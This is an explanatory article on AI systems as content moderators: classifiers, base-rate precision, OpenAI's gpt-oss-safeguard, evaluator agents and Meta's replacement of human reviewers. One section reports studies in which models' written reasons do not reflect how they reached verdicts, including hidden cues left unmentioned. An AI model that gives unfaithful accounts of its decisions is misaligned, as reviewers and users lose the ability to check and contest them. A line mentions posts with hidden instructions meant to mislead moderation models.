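# AI systems as front-line content moderators, and AI judges of AI-written content

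## How platforms decide what stays up, and how those decisions are scored

Content moderation means deciding whether a post or an account breaks a platform's rules, and acting on that decision. Every large service that publishes what its users write or film does it, including Facebook, Instagram, YouTube, TikTok, Reddit and X. For most of these services' history, people made the difficult decisions, while software found material for them to review and handled the clear cases. Since the mid-2020s, platforms have been handing the first decision to large language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, because these models can judge whether a post breaks a written policy. A language model in this role is an AI judge. If it can also gather context, remove a post or pass the case to a person, it is an evaluator agent. Some AI judges now assess text that other language models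 wrote.

These systems are taking over a job that already had its own rulebooks, routines and ways of counting mistakes.

### Rules, reviewers and appeals

Facebook opened in 2004 without a clear policy on what people could post. It set up a moderation team in 2009 and published its first Community Standards in 2011, with a section on hate speech about 50 words long. Keydar, Mor and colleagues (2026) tracked that section through its later versions in *Bending the Rules*. It grew to about 300 words by May 2018 and 1,600 by the end of 2024, then shrank to roughly 1,300 after Meta, Facebook's parent company, relaxed the policy in January 2025.

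Definitions, examples and exceptions account for most of the growth. The current text defines a slur, lists animals to which users may not compare particular groups, and lets users quote a slur to condemn it. Keydar and colleagues describe this as a move from standards to rules, in the legal sense of those words. A ban on driving at an unreasonable speed is a standard, because whoever enforces it must judge what is unreasonable, while a limit of 50 miles an hour is a rule. A company that needs thousands of people to reach the same answer on the same post has an obvious reason to prefer rules. Facebook had been giving its reviewers more detailed instructions than it gave its users, and it made those instructions public only in April 2018.

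Many of the reviewers work for outside contractors. Meta has relied on tens of thousands of them, employed by vendors in countries including the United States, India, Spain and the Philippines, according to The Tech Portal's *Meta to use AI for content moderation, reducing reliance on third-party vendors* (2026). Cases reach reviewers through a queue. On YouTube, any logged-in user can report a video, software also flags videos, and reviewers work through the reports around the clock. Reviewers cannot see everything at once, so the most urgent cases need to come first. Facebook's *Hard Questions* (2018) compares ordering the queue to triage in an emergency room, where the posts likely to do the most harm are reviewed first.

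The reviewer checks the post against the instructions and picks an outcome: leave it up, cover it with a warning screen, limit its spread, remove it, or suspend the account behind it. According to YouTube's *Our Policies*, YouTube notifies creators when it removes a video and lets them appeal. If an appeal succeeds, YouTube restores the video. Appeals give users a remedy and are one of the few signs of a mistake that a platform receives without looking.

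### From matching to reading

The oldest automated moderation tools look for copies. Software converts an image or video into a short string of characters, called a hash, and compares it with the hashes of previously identified material. YouTube announced Content ID, which finds copyrighted material this way, in 2007. Microsoft and the computer scientist Hany Farid followed in 2009 with PhotoDNA, which finds images of child sexual abuse, and in 2016 several large companies announced a shared database for terrorist material. *An Advocate's Guide to Automated Content Moderation* (Kayyali, 2025) gives these dates and notes that the method finds only duplicates and near-duplicates of known items.

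Word lists apply the same idea to text, but more crudely. On Reddit, where volunteers run each community, a filter once removed a comment containing the word "entrenched" because the letters "tren" were on a list meant to catch discussion of transgender topics. In *The Gray Area*, Alipour, Phadke and colleagues (2026) found this and many similar examples in the public logs of Reddit moderators.

Classifiers came into use around 2016, by the account of Bernard (2025), in *Researchers Explore the Use of LLMs for Content Moderation*. A classifier is a model that learns from labelled examples to sort items into fixed categories, such as hate speech and everything else. It never reads the policy; it picks up whatever patterns separate the posts that people labelled as violations from the posts that they did not. That lets it flag a post that nobody has seen before, which matching cannot do. In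 2017 software found 24% of the hate speech that Facebook removed before any user reported it, and by November 2020 the figure was 94.7%. (The number is silent on how much harmless speech the software caught as well.)

A classifier gives each post a score, and the platform decides what to do at each score level. Kayyali describes hate speech classifiers that removed posts automatically only at very high confidence. At lower confidence, they sent the case to a human reviewer, a step known as escalation. Classifiers are expensive because people have to label thousands of examples by hand. When the policy changes, some of those labels become wrong and the platform has to retrain the model.

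A platform that moderates with a language model gives it the written rules and a post, and asks for a verdict and a reason. The platform can change its policy by editing the rules. Language models have mostly worked alongside classifiers because, as Kath, Badhe and colleagues (2026) explain in *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline*, running a large model on every post is often too slow and too expensive. Instead, a small, fast model screens every post, and the large one handles sarcasm, coded insults and other cases that the small one judges poorly. Meta said in January 2025 that it had begun to use language models for a second opinion before acting on some content, and in March 2026 it announced that AI would take over most of the work of its contract reviewers. Perspective, a Google classifier that many publishers used to score comments for toxicity, will close on December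 31, 2026, according to Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

Keydar and colleagues warn that, under the new method, the policy a platform enforces may drift from the one it published. If the instructions mention hate speech without defining it, for example, the model relies on whatever it learned about the term in training. Longer instructions reduce this drift but probably do not eliminate it, because a model that followed every line literally would lose the ability to take context into account, which made it worth using.

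### The spring of 2020

In March 2020 the pandemic emptied platforms' review offices, giving them an early trial of moderation with few people. YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020) explains that the company could either limit enforcement to what its remaining reviewers were able to check, leaving more violating videos up, or let software remove videos without human review, knowing that some were harmless. It chose the second. Between April and June it removed slightly more than 11.4 million videos, nearly double the previous quarter's number according to The Jakarta Post's *YouTube video removals soar as software enforces rules* (2020) and more than double according to YouTube. Appeals rose from 165,941 to 325,439, as MyJoyOnline reported, and the share of appeals that ended with the video back online rose from 25% to 50%. Owners appealed fewer than 3% of removals,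 and presumably those with a good case appealed more often, so the 50% figure can't be applied to all removals. YouTube reinstated 161,000 videos, according to TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators*. That is about 1.4% of removals and is better read as a minimum error rate. YouTube softened the effect by withholding strikes, its formal penalties against a channel, unless a person had reviewed the video or the system's confidence was very high. By September it was planning to bring back more human review, according to the Taiwan FactCheck Center's *AI執法過當 YouTube擬重增人工審查比重* (2020).

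Facebook acted on 22.5 million pieces of hate speech in the second quarter of 2020, up from 9.6 million in the first, an increase that Rosen (2020), in *Community Standards Enforcement Report, August 2020*, attributed to better and wider automation in several languages. Over the same months, its actions on suicide and self-injury content fell from 1.7 million to 911,000, according to Gizmodo's *Facebook Says Covid-19 Shutdowns Hurt Its Ability to Fight Suicide, Self-Injury* (2020). Facebook said in its *Press Call Transcript* (2020) that such material was too graphic for people to review at home, and its software for finding copies depends on reviewers to help identify the originals. On Instagram, actions in the same category rose from 277,400 in the second quarter to 1.3 million in the third, according to Facebook's *Community Standards Enforcement Report, November 2020* (2020). It is hard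 to tell whether the additional hate speech removals were correct, because Facebook could not always offer appeals that spring. It also stopped measuring how much nudity and graphic violence its users were seeing, so there is the least evidence of accuracy for the months when software made the most decisions. The digital-rights group EFF asked in 2020 that the new automation be temporary, and wrote in 2026 that it had become permanent.

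### Counting mistakes

A moderation system's false-alarm rate is the share of harmless posts that it treats as violations, and its miss rate is the share of violating posts that it leaves up. Precision is the share of flagged posts that break the rules. Prevalence is the share of all posts that break the rules, whether or not the system flags them.

Suppose, for example, that users publish 1,000,000 posts and 1% of them break the rules. A moderation system misses 10% of the violations and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless posts.

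| | Break the rules | Harmless | All posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed | 9,000 | 9,900 | 18,900 |
| Left up | 1,000 | 980,100 | 981,100 |
| Total | 10,000 | 990,000 | 1,000,000 |

Of the 18,900 posts that the system removes, 9,000 deserve it. Its precision is 9,000 / 18,900, or about 48%, so more than half of its removals are mistakes, although it errs on only one harmless post in a hundred. The reason is that there are 99 harmless posts for every violating one, and 1% of a very large group can outnumber 90% of a small one. Statisticians call this the base-rate effect. With prevalence p, miss rate m and false-alarm rate f,

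precision = p(1 − m) / [p(1 − m) + (1 − p)f].

With the same two error rates, precision would be 91% if one in ten posts broke the rules and 8% if one in a thousand did. If 1% of posts broke the rules, the system would have to cut its false-alarm rate from 1% to about 0.1% to reach 90% precision.

Overall accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right, hides the problem. The system in the table is 98.9% accurate, but a system that removed nothing would be 99% accurate. Kayyali warns that a platform can call a classifier "99% accurate" and mean any of several different measurements.

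It also shows that reviewers in the older arrangement were catching the software's mistakes. YouTube says that every quarter its reviewers find nothing wrong with millions of videos that software has flagged. If people check the 18,900 flagged posts before the platform acts on them, most of the 9,900 mistakes never affect a user. Without that check, each mistake stands until someone appeals or an audit finds it.

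Real figures for precision are recent. In 2019, a group of outside experts recommended that Facebook publish the accuracy of its enforcement (Plumb, *An Independent Report on How We Measure Content Moderation*, 2019). Meta first did so in its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), which put precision at more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram. At the end of June 2026 the averages were around 91% and 92%, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026). These numbers cover the decisions of people and software together, and they are far better than 48%. Meta also said that in the 2025 quarter it had removed less than 0.1% of all content by mistake. This is consistent with roughly one removal in ten being wrong, because Meta removes less than 1% of what people post. But people posted hundreds of billions of items, and wrongly removing even 0.01%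 of a hundred billion would mean ten million mistakes.

Precision doesn't account for the violating posts that moderation misses. To capture those, Meta reports prevalence, the percentage of views that were of violating posts. A view is counted each time a post appears on someone's screen, and staff review a random sample of views to estimate the percentage. Meta counts views, rather than posts as in the table above, because one violating post might reach a million people and another nobody, according to its *Prevalence metric*. In the second quarter of 2026, nudity and sexual activity that broke the rules made up 0.07% to 0.08% of views on Facebook. A low figure alone doesn't show whether few people post such material or Meta catches it quickly.

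Systems that attach a confidence to each verdict can also be scored on calibration, which is how closely their stated confidence matches how often they are right. In a well-calibrated system, about nine in ten verdicts given at 90% confidence are correct. Researchers often report the average gap between confidence and accuracy as a single number, the expected calibration error. Calibration matters because platforms sort cases by confidence. A platform might remove posts automatically at 95% confidence and send less certain cases to reviewers. If the system is right only 70% of the time at 95% confidence, three in ten of those automatic removals are wrong, and no reviewer sees them.

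### Who decides what the right answer was

These calculations assume that somebody knows which posts break the rules. In practice, that judgment comes from people applying the same policy. Meta estimates precision by having people label a sample of the items it acted on, according to its *Precision* (2025). Sometimes two people label the same item, and a third settles any disagreement. A removal therefore counts as correct if this panel would have made it, and "accuracy" in most studies of moderation likewise means agreement with a chosen panel.

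Human annotators agree with each other less than an outsider might expect. *HateModerate* (2023), a collection of test sentences built on Facebook's hate speech policy, had annotators check whether each example matched the guideline it was meant to illustrate. They agreed 89.64% of the time on the hateful examples. But when almost every example is a match, two people labeling at random in the same proportions would also agree often. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this; it is 1 when agreement is perfect and 0 when it is no better than chance. Alpha was 0.81 for the non-hateful examples but only 0.52 for the hateful ones, which implies that chance alone would have produced about 78% agreement on the hateful examples.

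Annotators disagree more about some kinds of posts than others. For *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), two annotators labelled posts from the social network Bluesky after settling on detailed guidelines. They agreed on every post chosen as safe, but differed on 163 of the posts that Bluesky had moderated and on 120 that were similar to those, mostly over rudeness, intolerance and threats. A test set full of easy posts will therefore make both people and models look reliable, when the quality of a moderation system depends on how it handles contested posts.

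Errors in the answer key can also be larger than the errors it is supposed to measure. *Supporting Human Raters with the Detection of Harmful Content* (2024) treats the labels of trained policy raters as the truth, and its researchers re-checked 500 of them. At most 2% of the comments marked as violations looked harmless on the second reading, but 8% of those marked as harmless looked like violations. If an AI judge flagged that 8%, each flag would count as a false alarm, even though the researchers would have agreed with it. They kept the original labels because they were not trained raters, which seems reasonable. Still, a false-alarm rate of 1%, like the one in the worked example, is hard to measure against an answer key this uncertain.

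To study disagreement in ordinary moderation work, Alipour and colleagues examined Reddit's logs of 4.3 million actions by moderators in 24 communities over five years. They found that 13.54% of the actions belonged to cases in which one moderator had contradicted another. That figure comes from mostly political communities, and in 87% of the disputed sequences a bot acted first and a person acted last, so much of the disagreement is people correcting keyword filters. The researchers also gave six language models the community's rules and a comment, and asked whether to approve or remove it. The best model, Llama 70B, scored 0.61 on cases that human moderators had not disputed and 0.51 on cases that they had, on a scale where guessing gives about 0.5. Far stronger models exist now, but they would face the same difficulty on the disputed cases, because the study counts the last action as the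 right answer, and when two moderators disagree, the last action may reflect little more than who came back to the thread later.

The panel's labelling can also change over time. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) gives the prevalence of nudity on Instagram as 0.06% to 0.07% of views in one quarter and 0.09% to 0.11% in the next. Meta attributes the increase to changes in the training and workflow of the reviewers who label the samples, not to a real rise in nudity. The same report announces that AI tools will begin to help measure prevalence, so the figures used to score moderation will also depend partly on a model's judgement.

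## OpenAI's policy-reading models: how an evaluator agent decides a case

OpenAI's *Using GPT-4 for content moderation* (August 2023) proposed that platforms moderate with GPT-4, the company's leading model at the time, and described a process for writing and testing policies. Experts write a guideline and label a small number of examples to serve as the answer key. GPT-4 reads the guideline and labels the same examples without seeing the experts' answers. Where the labels differ, the experts prompt GPT-4 to explain its reasoning, look for ambiguity in the guideline, rewrite it and run the test again. OpenAI said this cut the time needed for a policy change from months to hours.

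OpenAI wanted people to keep deciding the complex edge cases, and warned that GPT-4 might have picked up biases in training. According to Semafor's *Can ChatGPT become a content moderator*, OpenAI had found that GPT-4 did better than lightly trained moderators but worse than experienced ones. When the model misreads a rule, the natural fix is to reword the rule. In *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT*, Neumann, Turk and colleagues (2026) worry that communities will end up with whatever rules a model can apply.

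### A model that takes the policy as input

On October 29, 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of models (120b and 20b) built for this kind of labelling. Anyone can download and modify them. They take a policy and a piece of text, and return a verdict with reasoning. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), they are a public version of an internal tool called Safety Reasoner. OpenAI trained that tool on policy-labelling tasks and rewarded it when its verdicts matched those of human experts. The training was meant to teach it to apply policies in general, so that a platform could supply its own.

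OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends that a policy contain instructions, definitions, criteria for what does and doesn't break the rules, and a few short examples of borderline cases. Policy writers should avoid words like "generally", state which rule applies when two conflict, and include a way to send ambiguous cases to manual review. The model can return just a yes or no, or a fuller record with the rule's number, a confidence level and a short rationale.

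The models can handle policies of about 10,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), but OpenAI's early testing suggested that 400 to 600 tokens work best. Real policies are much longer. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* puts Meta's at about 26,000 words and Bluesky's at 3,000. A platform therefore has to shorten its policy or select the part that applies to each post, and either step can introduce mistakes before the model runs.

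### Test results

OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports three classification tests. In the first, the model received several policies at once, and OpenAI counted an answer as correct only if it was right under every policy. For the other two, OpenAI used public collections of labelled text and reported F1, a score that is high only when both precision and the share of violations caught are high.

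| Model | All policies correct | OpenAI's 2022 moderation set (F1) | ToxicChat (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| Safety Reasoner | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b, before the extra training | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |

The 46.3% is less alarming than it looks because it counts only the cases where the model got every policy right. If each test had included five policies, and errors on them were independent, a model that was right 86% of the time on each policy would get all five right about 46% of the time. OpenAI did not publish the number of policies, so the accuracy on a single policy is unknown. The extra training clearly helped on this test but made much less difference on the public ones.

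OpenAI says gpt-oss-safeguard is too slow and expensive to run on everything users post, and that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still beat it.

*SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026), an outside test, found a more specific weakness in the larger gpt-oss-safeguard, which had trouble working out which rules in a policy affected each other. The researchers wrote policies for 1,000 chatbot conversations and asked models to list every rule that each conversation broke. When the rules were independent of each other, gpt-oss-safeguard got 38.6% of the lists exactly right. When the researchers added exceptions and conditions, this fell to 2.0%, while GPT-5.5, the best general model overall, fell from 54.0% to 35.3%. The researchers then gave gpt-oss-safeguard one rule at a time, with the relevant parts of the policy already gathered. It got 42.3% of the lists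 right on the policies with exceptions, so it could apply most of the rules individually.

Requiring an exact list of about six broken rules is stricter than most platforms need, and language models wrote both the conversations and the policies. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* used real posts instead, and classified 2.7% of a random sample of 1,000 Bluesky posts as breaking the rules. Google's Gemini 3.5, given the full policy, caught about 18 of those 27 posts and wrongly flagged about 15 others. Bluesky's own system caught about three and wrongly flagged none. Gemini's F1 was 0.60 against 0.22 for Bluesky's system, but a platform that dislikes wrongful removals might reasonably prefer Bluesky's.

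OpenAI does not appear to have released a successor to gpt-oss-safeguard. In March 2026 it published ready-made policies that work with the model and cover risks to teenagers, according to Techzine's *OpenAI launches tools to help develop safer apps*. Its November 2026 tool for finding images of child sexual abuse is a trained classifier. It gives each image a risk score so reviewers can look at the most likely cases first, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI steps up child safety with new image classifier and ChatGPT warnings*.

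### One post, from intake to log

A model that returns a verdict is only one part of an evaluator agent. Suppose someone writes on a town's discussion forum, "The rats are back in the square. Someone bring a hose," and attaches a photo of overflowing bins beside a row of tents. The forum's rule 4.2 forbids comparing people to animals because of their religion, nationality or immigration status, but complaints about real animals are fine. This example, including the scores below, is invented, and real systems differ in their details.

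**Intake.** The system records the post, its language and the time, and notes that another user has reported it as hate speech.

**First filter.** A small classifier gives the post a score of 0.4. The forum sends every post above 0.1 for a closer look. It sets this threshold low because a violation the filter misses gets a second reading only if a user reports it.

**Context.** The agent fetches the thread, the account's history and any links, and examines the photo. The thread began with a news story about asylum seekers camping in the square. The account has no earlier violations, and in the spring its owner complained about rats behind a café. Published tests provide little evidence about this step. The Bluesky study, for example, gave models each post without its thread or linked pages, and lists both omissions as gaps.

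The agent searches the policy and selects rule 4.2, along with its definitions and exceptions. It also selects a rule on threats because of the hose.

The model decides that the post breaks rule 4.2, with a confidence of 0.7. Its rationale is that the user is calling the asylum seekers rats.

The forum is set to remove posts automatically at a confidence of 0.95 or more and to send less certain violations to a person. At 0.7, the post stays up while it waits for review, but the forum stops recommending it.

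**Escalation.** A reviewer receives the post, the context, the rule and the rationale.

The system logs all of this along with the model and policy versions. Otherwise nobody could tell later whether a mistake came from the rule or from the model's reading of it.

The first filter is meant to save money. Running Gemini 3.5 on the Bluesky study's 4,000 posts cost between $26 and $49, depending on how much of the policy the prompt included. At the higher figure, a million posts would cost about $12,000. Suppose that 1% of them break the rules, and that a filter passes on 95% of the violations and 5% of the harmless posts. The large model then processes 59,000 posts, for about $700. But the filter misses 500 of the 10,000 violations, and if the large model misses a tenth of the rest, or 950, the whole system misses 1,450, or 14.5%. A better large model could miss fewer than 950, but it couldn't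 recover the 500 that the filter didn't pass on.

For topics such as biology and self-harm, OpenAI uses small classifiers to select what Safety Reasoner evaluates. It sometimes runs Safety Reasoner in the background so that users don't have to wait for a verdict. Even so, safety reasoning has used as much as 16% of total computing power in some of OpenAI's launches.

### The same post in front of a reviewer

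A reviewer without the agent might work through a decision tree like this one:

1. Does the post refer to people? If not, or if it is unclear, leave it up.
2. Does it single them out for their religion, nationality or immigration status? If not, check the other rules.
3. Does it compare them to an animal? If not, check the other rules.
4. Is the user quoting the comparison in order to condemn it? If so, leave it up. If not, remove it.

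The reviewer stops at the first question because the photo shows both bins and tents, which makes the target unclear, so the post stays up. The agent had the same rule and more context, and had leaned towards removal.

The tree isolates the doubt about whether "rats" means people and specifies how to handle it. The model's 0.7 combines that doubt with every other consideration, so a reader can't tell them apart. The forum could ask the model the four questions separately. Zhang and colleagues' results with one rule at a time suggest this would help, although it would take more calls to the model.

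The agent has read the thread, the news story and months of the account's posts, which a reviewer with a long queue would probably not open. But a local volunteer might know that the square has had a rat problem all summer. Neumann and colleagues argue that communities lose this kind of knowledge when their members stop moderating.

### PwC's case for evaluator agents

The term "evaluator agent", as used here, comes from PwC's *Reinventing Trust and Safety operations with agentic AI* (July 2026). PwC is a consultancy that advises companies on such projects, and it argues for adoption. It predicts that once a system is running, the cost of each additional case will approach zero, whereas costs now rise with the number of cases and reviewers. Human decisions vary with training, interpretation and fatigue, but PwC says agents apply one policy consistently, adopt policy changes the same day and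 document every decision. It gives no measurements to support these claims.

The claim about cost is roughly right if the comparison is with human labour. A cent or so per post is much less than the cost of a reviewer's time, but it would still be a significant expense for a platform with billions of posts.

A model that misapplies a rule repeats the mistake across the whole platform, not just in one reviewer's queue. Models also differ systematically in how they apply the same policy. Given the same Bluesky policy, Google's Gemma 4 often labelled posts as rude that Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 labelled safe. Gemma tended to cite the definition of rudeness, and Qwen the exceptions to it. Switching from one model to the other would in effect change a platform's policy, even if the written rules stayed the same.

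PwC advises starting with high-volume work under clear rules. Where decisions depend on context, judgment and changing social norms, it says that "autonomous execution may be premature" and that AI can support human decisions instead. It also suggests a pilot in which the agent judges, for example, more than 1,000 cases alongside human reviewers. If those were random posts, the pilot would contain too few violations to measure the miss rate precisely (the Bluesky sample had 27). Cases from the review queue would include more violations, but would leave out everything the first filter had dropped.

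Another proposal is that models should decide easy cases alone and, in hard ones, give their reasons to a person who decides. Kath and colleagues describe the second part, in which models summarise long threads for reviewers and draft explanations based on the policy. Neumann and colleagues would limit models to assisting people in all cases, because a model cannot take responsibility for a decision that a user wants to contest. PwC's current advice is fairly close to the split between easy and hard cases, but differs mainly in treating the limit on models as temporary, with agents moving into further areas as the tools mature.

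The division depends on sorting the easy cases from the hard ones. PwC sorts by type of work, but a single queue for hate speech will contain both obvious slurs and the post about rats. Sorting by the model's confidence is finer, but it fails when the model is confident and wrong. People are also not obviously more accurate on the hard cases. In the Bluesky study, two researchers reviewed posts that one model had called rude and the other safe, and they agreed on which decision was better only 40% of the time. The reason to give such posts to a person may have to be accountability more than accuracy.

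### Whether an edit to the policy works

Suppose the forum adds a sentence to rule 4.2: "Leave the post up if it could plausibly refer to real animals." The verdict on the rats post should change, while verdicts on clear insults should stay the same.

When the Bluesky researchers added detailed enforcement rules to a policy that only listed labels, models flagged roughly half as many posts, and their F1 rose by up to 25%. More detail therefore helps on average, but a model may not follow a particular change.

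*PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested that directly with images. It paired each of 265 images with several policies, so that nearly every image was acceptable under some and forbidden under others. A policy for medical education might allow nudity, for example, while one for a family service would block it. The paper's main score gives credit only when a model handles these reversals correctly. The best general model, Gemini 3 Flash, scored 50.6 out of 100, GPT-5.4 scored 45.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 18.8. Llama Guard 4, a safety model trained on a fixed list of harms, scored 1.6. Ordinary measures such as F1 can hide the problem. One small model had an F1 of 61.0, higher than GPT-5.4's, but scored 2.4 on reversals, apparently because it responded to the picture and largely ignored the policy.

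Training can improve this. Song and colleagues trained a small model on matched pairs with the same image but different policies, and it reached 72.1. Some of the remaining gap may be due to the answer key, since people who judged the images without seeing the key agreed with it only about 89% of the time. Newer models may also do better, and results on images may not carry over to text. But the results are poor enough that a platform shouldn't assume an edit has worked.

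An edit can also change decisions it was not meant to affect. *Case as Judge* (2026) warns that minor changes in wording or presentation can alter verdicts on unchanged posts. The length of the prompt and the position of the relevant information also matter, and the order in which the prompt lists the possible answers can too. The paper instead proposes storing past decisions and deciding each new post by a vote among the most similar ones. Under that system, a platform changes its policy by relabelling old cases.

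Platforms with written rules can test an edit before it goes live, and OpenAI recommends testing new policies with gpt-oss-safeguard. The golden set from 2023 is useful for this if it includes both posts whose verdict should change and posts whose verdict should not. The test checks only the policy, but the model also reads the post, and users can write posts designed to mislead it, for instance by hiding instructions in the text.

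### Whether the written reasons explain the verdict

A model like gpt-oss-safeguard writes out its reasoning before it gives a verdict, and it can add a short rationale afterwards. In its guide, OpenAI tells developers to have the model decide first and then justify that decision in the rationale. Reviewers and users are most likely to see the rationale.

*LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) distinguishes plausible explanations, which convince a reader, from faithful ones, which identify what produced the decision.

 

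Several findings suggest that a model's written reasons often don't reflect how it reached its decision. OpenAI warns that gpt-oss-safeguard's reasoning can contain invented content, including language that doesn't reflect the policy the model was given. In *ConsisGuard*, Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026) found safety models whose reasoning identified a harm but whose verdict was "safe", and others whose reasoning supported leaving the text alone but whose verdict was "unsafe". *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) summarises earlier experiments in which models used hidden cues to reach an answer but didn't mention them in their reasoning.

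The reasoning may also have little influence on the verdict. Na (2026), in *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, trained the same small model twice on the same examples, once with written reasoning and once with verdicts alone. The F1 scores were 81.35 and 81.42. When Na had a reasoning model generate its reasoning again, the verdict changed on only about 5% of inputs. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) reports 2.5% for text in a similar test.

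Stable verdicts are weak evidence on their own, because two sound arguments about the same post should reach the same conclusion. Na's stronger evidence is that the verdict could be read from the model's internal state early in the reasoning. But these tests mostly involve judging whether a text is harmful, which may not require much reasoning. Zhang and colleagues found that more reasoning made little difference to GPT-5.5 when rules were independent, but it raised the model's score by 5.5 points when rules had exceptions and by 14.5 points when the policy used unfamiliar concepts. The score here gave credit for nearly complete lists. Reasoning probably affects the verdict in complicated cases, though some of its sentences may still be inaccurate.

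The forum could test the rationale for the post about rats by removing the news story about asylum seekers and running the case again. If the model still found a violation with the same confidence, the story probably had little effect on the verdict, even if the rationale mentioned the people in the tents. The test takes only one more call to the model, so a platform could run it routinely on a sample of cases. The reviewer can also check whether "rats" refers to the asylum seekers, as the rationale states, by looking at the photo and the thread. This check is useful even if the rationale doesn't reflect how the model reached its decision.

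## Meta's replacement of human reviewers with language models

Meta is shifting decisions about Facebook and Instagram posts and accounts from human reviewers to language models, and cutting its reviewer workforce. Meta says the models make fewer mistakes than people. Some of its employees say the models remove harmless posts and that users now struggle to reach anyone who can help. Both accounts could be true, because Meta's figures are averages over many decisions, and employees are more likely to hear about the mistakes.

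### From clearing the queue to making the decision

Meta took its first steps toward replacing human reviewers with language models while it was trying to remove less content. In December 2024 it removed millions of items a day, and it estimated that one or two in every ten removals may have been mistakes, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025). From January 2025 it relied more on user reports to find less serious violations. It also switched off automated systems that made too many errors and required more confidence before removing content.

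By May 2025 Meta had trained some language models on its Community Standards to judge whether a post broke them. It said these models were beginning to outperform people in "select policy areas", which it did not name. It was also using models to take posts out of the reviewers' queue when it was highly confident that the posts were harmless. This second use is less risky for the people who write the posts, because a model that only clears the queue can't remove a post by mistake, though it can leave a violation up.

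In December 2025 Meta was testing more advanced models and reported that the latest ones had beaten both its automated systems and its reviewers at spotting fake celebrity accounts. It expected to move to them "over the next few years". Meta (2026) gave the same timetable on March 19, when it announced that the new systems would transform its enforcement and that it would rely less on outside vendors. Accenture is one of the companies it has paid for moderators, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026). Meta thought software was better suited to repeatedly reviewing graphic material and to keeping up with drug sellers and scammers who constantly change their tactics.

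The change happened faster than "the next few years" suggests. In June 2026 the Financial Times reported that language models had replaced about half of all human review requests, and that Meta planned to raise the share above 90% for some types of content by the end of the year.

Summaries of that report disagree about when Meta had replaced half of the requests. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* puts it in 2025. heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026) gives no date, and Social Media Today (2026) treats half as the share at the time of the report. The first half of 2026 is much more likely, because Meta was still describing tests in December 2025 and wrote in March 2026 that it was beginning to deploy the advanced systems. However, some of the replaced requests may date from 2025, since models were already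 clearing queues by then.

Half of human review requests is also less than half of all moderation decisions, because software was already acting on many posts without human review. It is unclear how many of the replaced requests ended in a removal. If most were harmless posts that a model approved, the change would have produced few wrongful removals, though it may have left more violations up. The 90% target is also narrower than it sounds. Two of the three summaries limit it to certain types of content, though Social Media Today took it to cover virtually all decisions about posts and ads.

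The Financial Times reported that the change should save Meta billions of dollars a year. Meta disputes that cost is the motive and cites accuracy instead. The newspaper also reported that Meta had been using Google's Gemini for moderation and had recently told staff to switch to its own model, Muse Spark.

### Tests before deployment, and decisions left to people

Before an AI system makes real decisions, Meta compares its decisions with those of the company's most experienced reviewers, according to Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026). Meta deploys only systems that have consistently done better than current methods. Each model must also meet accuracy benchmarks, whose values Meta does not give, and the company keeps measuring accuracy after launch. Meta promises to move to "AI-first enforcement" only when the technology has outperformed the existing systems in all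 of the company's tests.

People continue to write the policies and to train and evaluate the models. They also make the final decision when someone appeals the loss of an account, and handle reports to law enforcement. The Community Standards stay the same, and users can still report posts and appeal removals.

The testing seems to treat the most experienced reviewers' decisions as the correct answers and require the model to beat the ordinary review operation, including contractors. If so, "better than humans" means that the model agrees with the experts more often than the average reviewer does, not that it is better than the experts. In 2023, OpenAI found that experienced moderators outperformed GPT-4. If a platform's model falls between its average reviewers and its experts, using it to replace the newest reviewers would improve moderation, but using it to replace the best ones would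 make moderation worse.

The models learned partly from human reviewers' past decisions, including, according to heise online, decisions on appeals. A model trained on people's decisions can make fewer mistakes than they do. Suppose three reviewers each judge a post correctly 90% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. A majority vote among them would be right 97.2% of the time (0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1). Training on many reviewers' decisions can have a similar effect, because one tired reviewer's slip doesn't form a pattern for the model to learn.

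A model can learn mistakes that most reviewers share, because those mistakes form a pattern. If reviewers regularly misread a dialect expression as a slur, the model will learn to misread it too. If the experts who write the answer key make the same mistake, the model's error will count as correct in testing. Decisions on appeal are probably better training material, since someone has looked at the post a second time, but they cover only the users who appealed. As reviewers leave, there will be fewer new decisions of either kind to learn from.

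### What Meta's figures can show

Meta published most of its results in March 2026 and gave a broader comparison with human reviewers later in the year.

| Area | Result | What a reader would need to interpret it |
|---|---|---|
| Adult sexual solicitation | Over twice as many violations caught as by review teams, with a mistake rate more than 60% lower | How many posts each side judged, and both mistake rates |
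| Scams aimed at login details | 5,000 attempts a day stopped that no review team had caught | The total number of attempts, and the number of false alarms |
| Impersonation | Over 80% fewer user reports about the most impersonated celebrities | The number of fake accounts still active |
| Scam ads and other serious violations in ads | 7% fewer views | What views would have been without the system |
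| Average across tests (later figure) | 13% fewer mistakes than people, 10% more violations found | Both error rates, the areas and languages in the tests |

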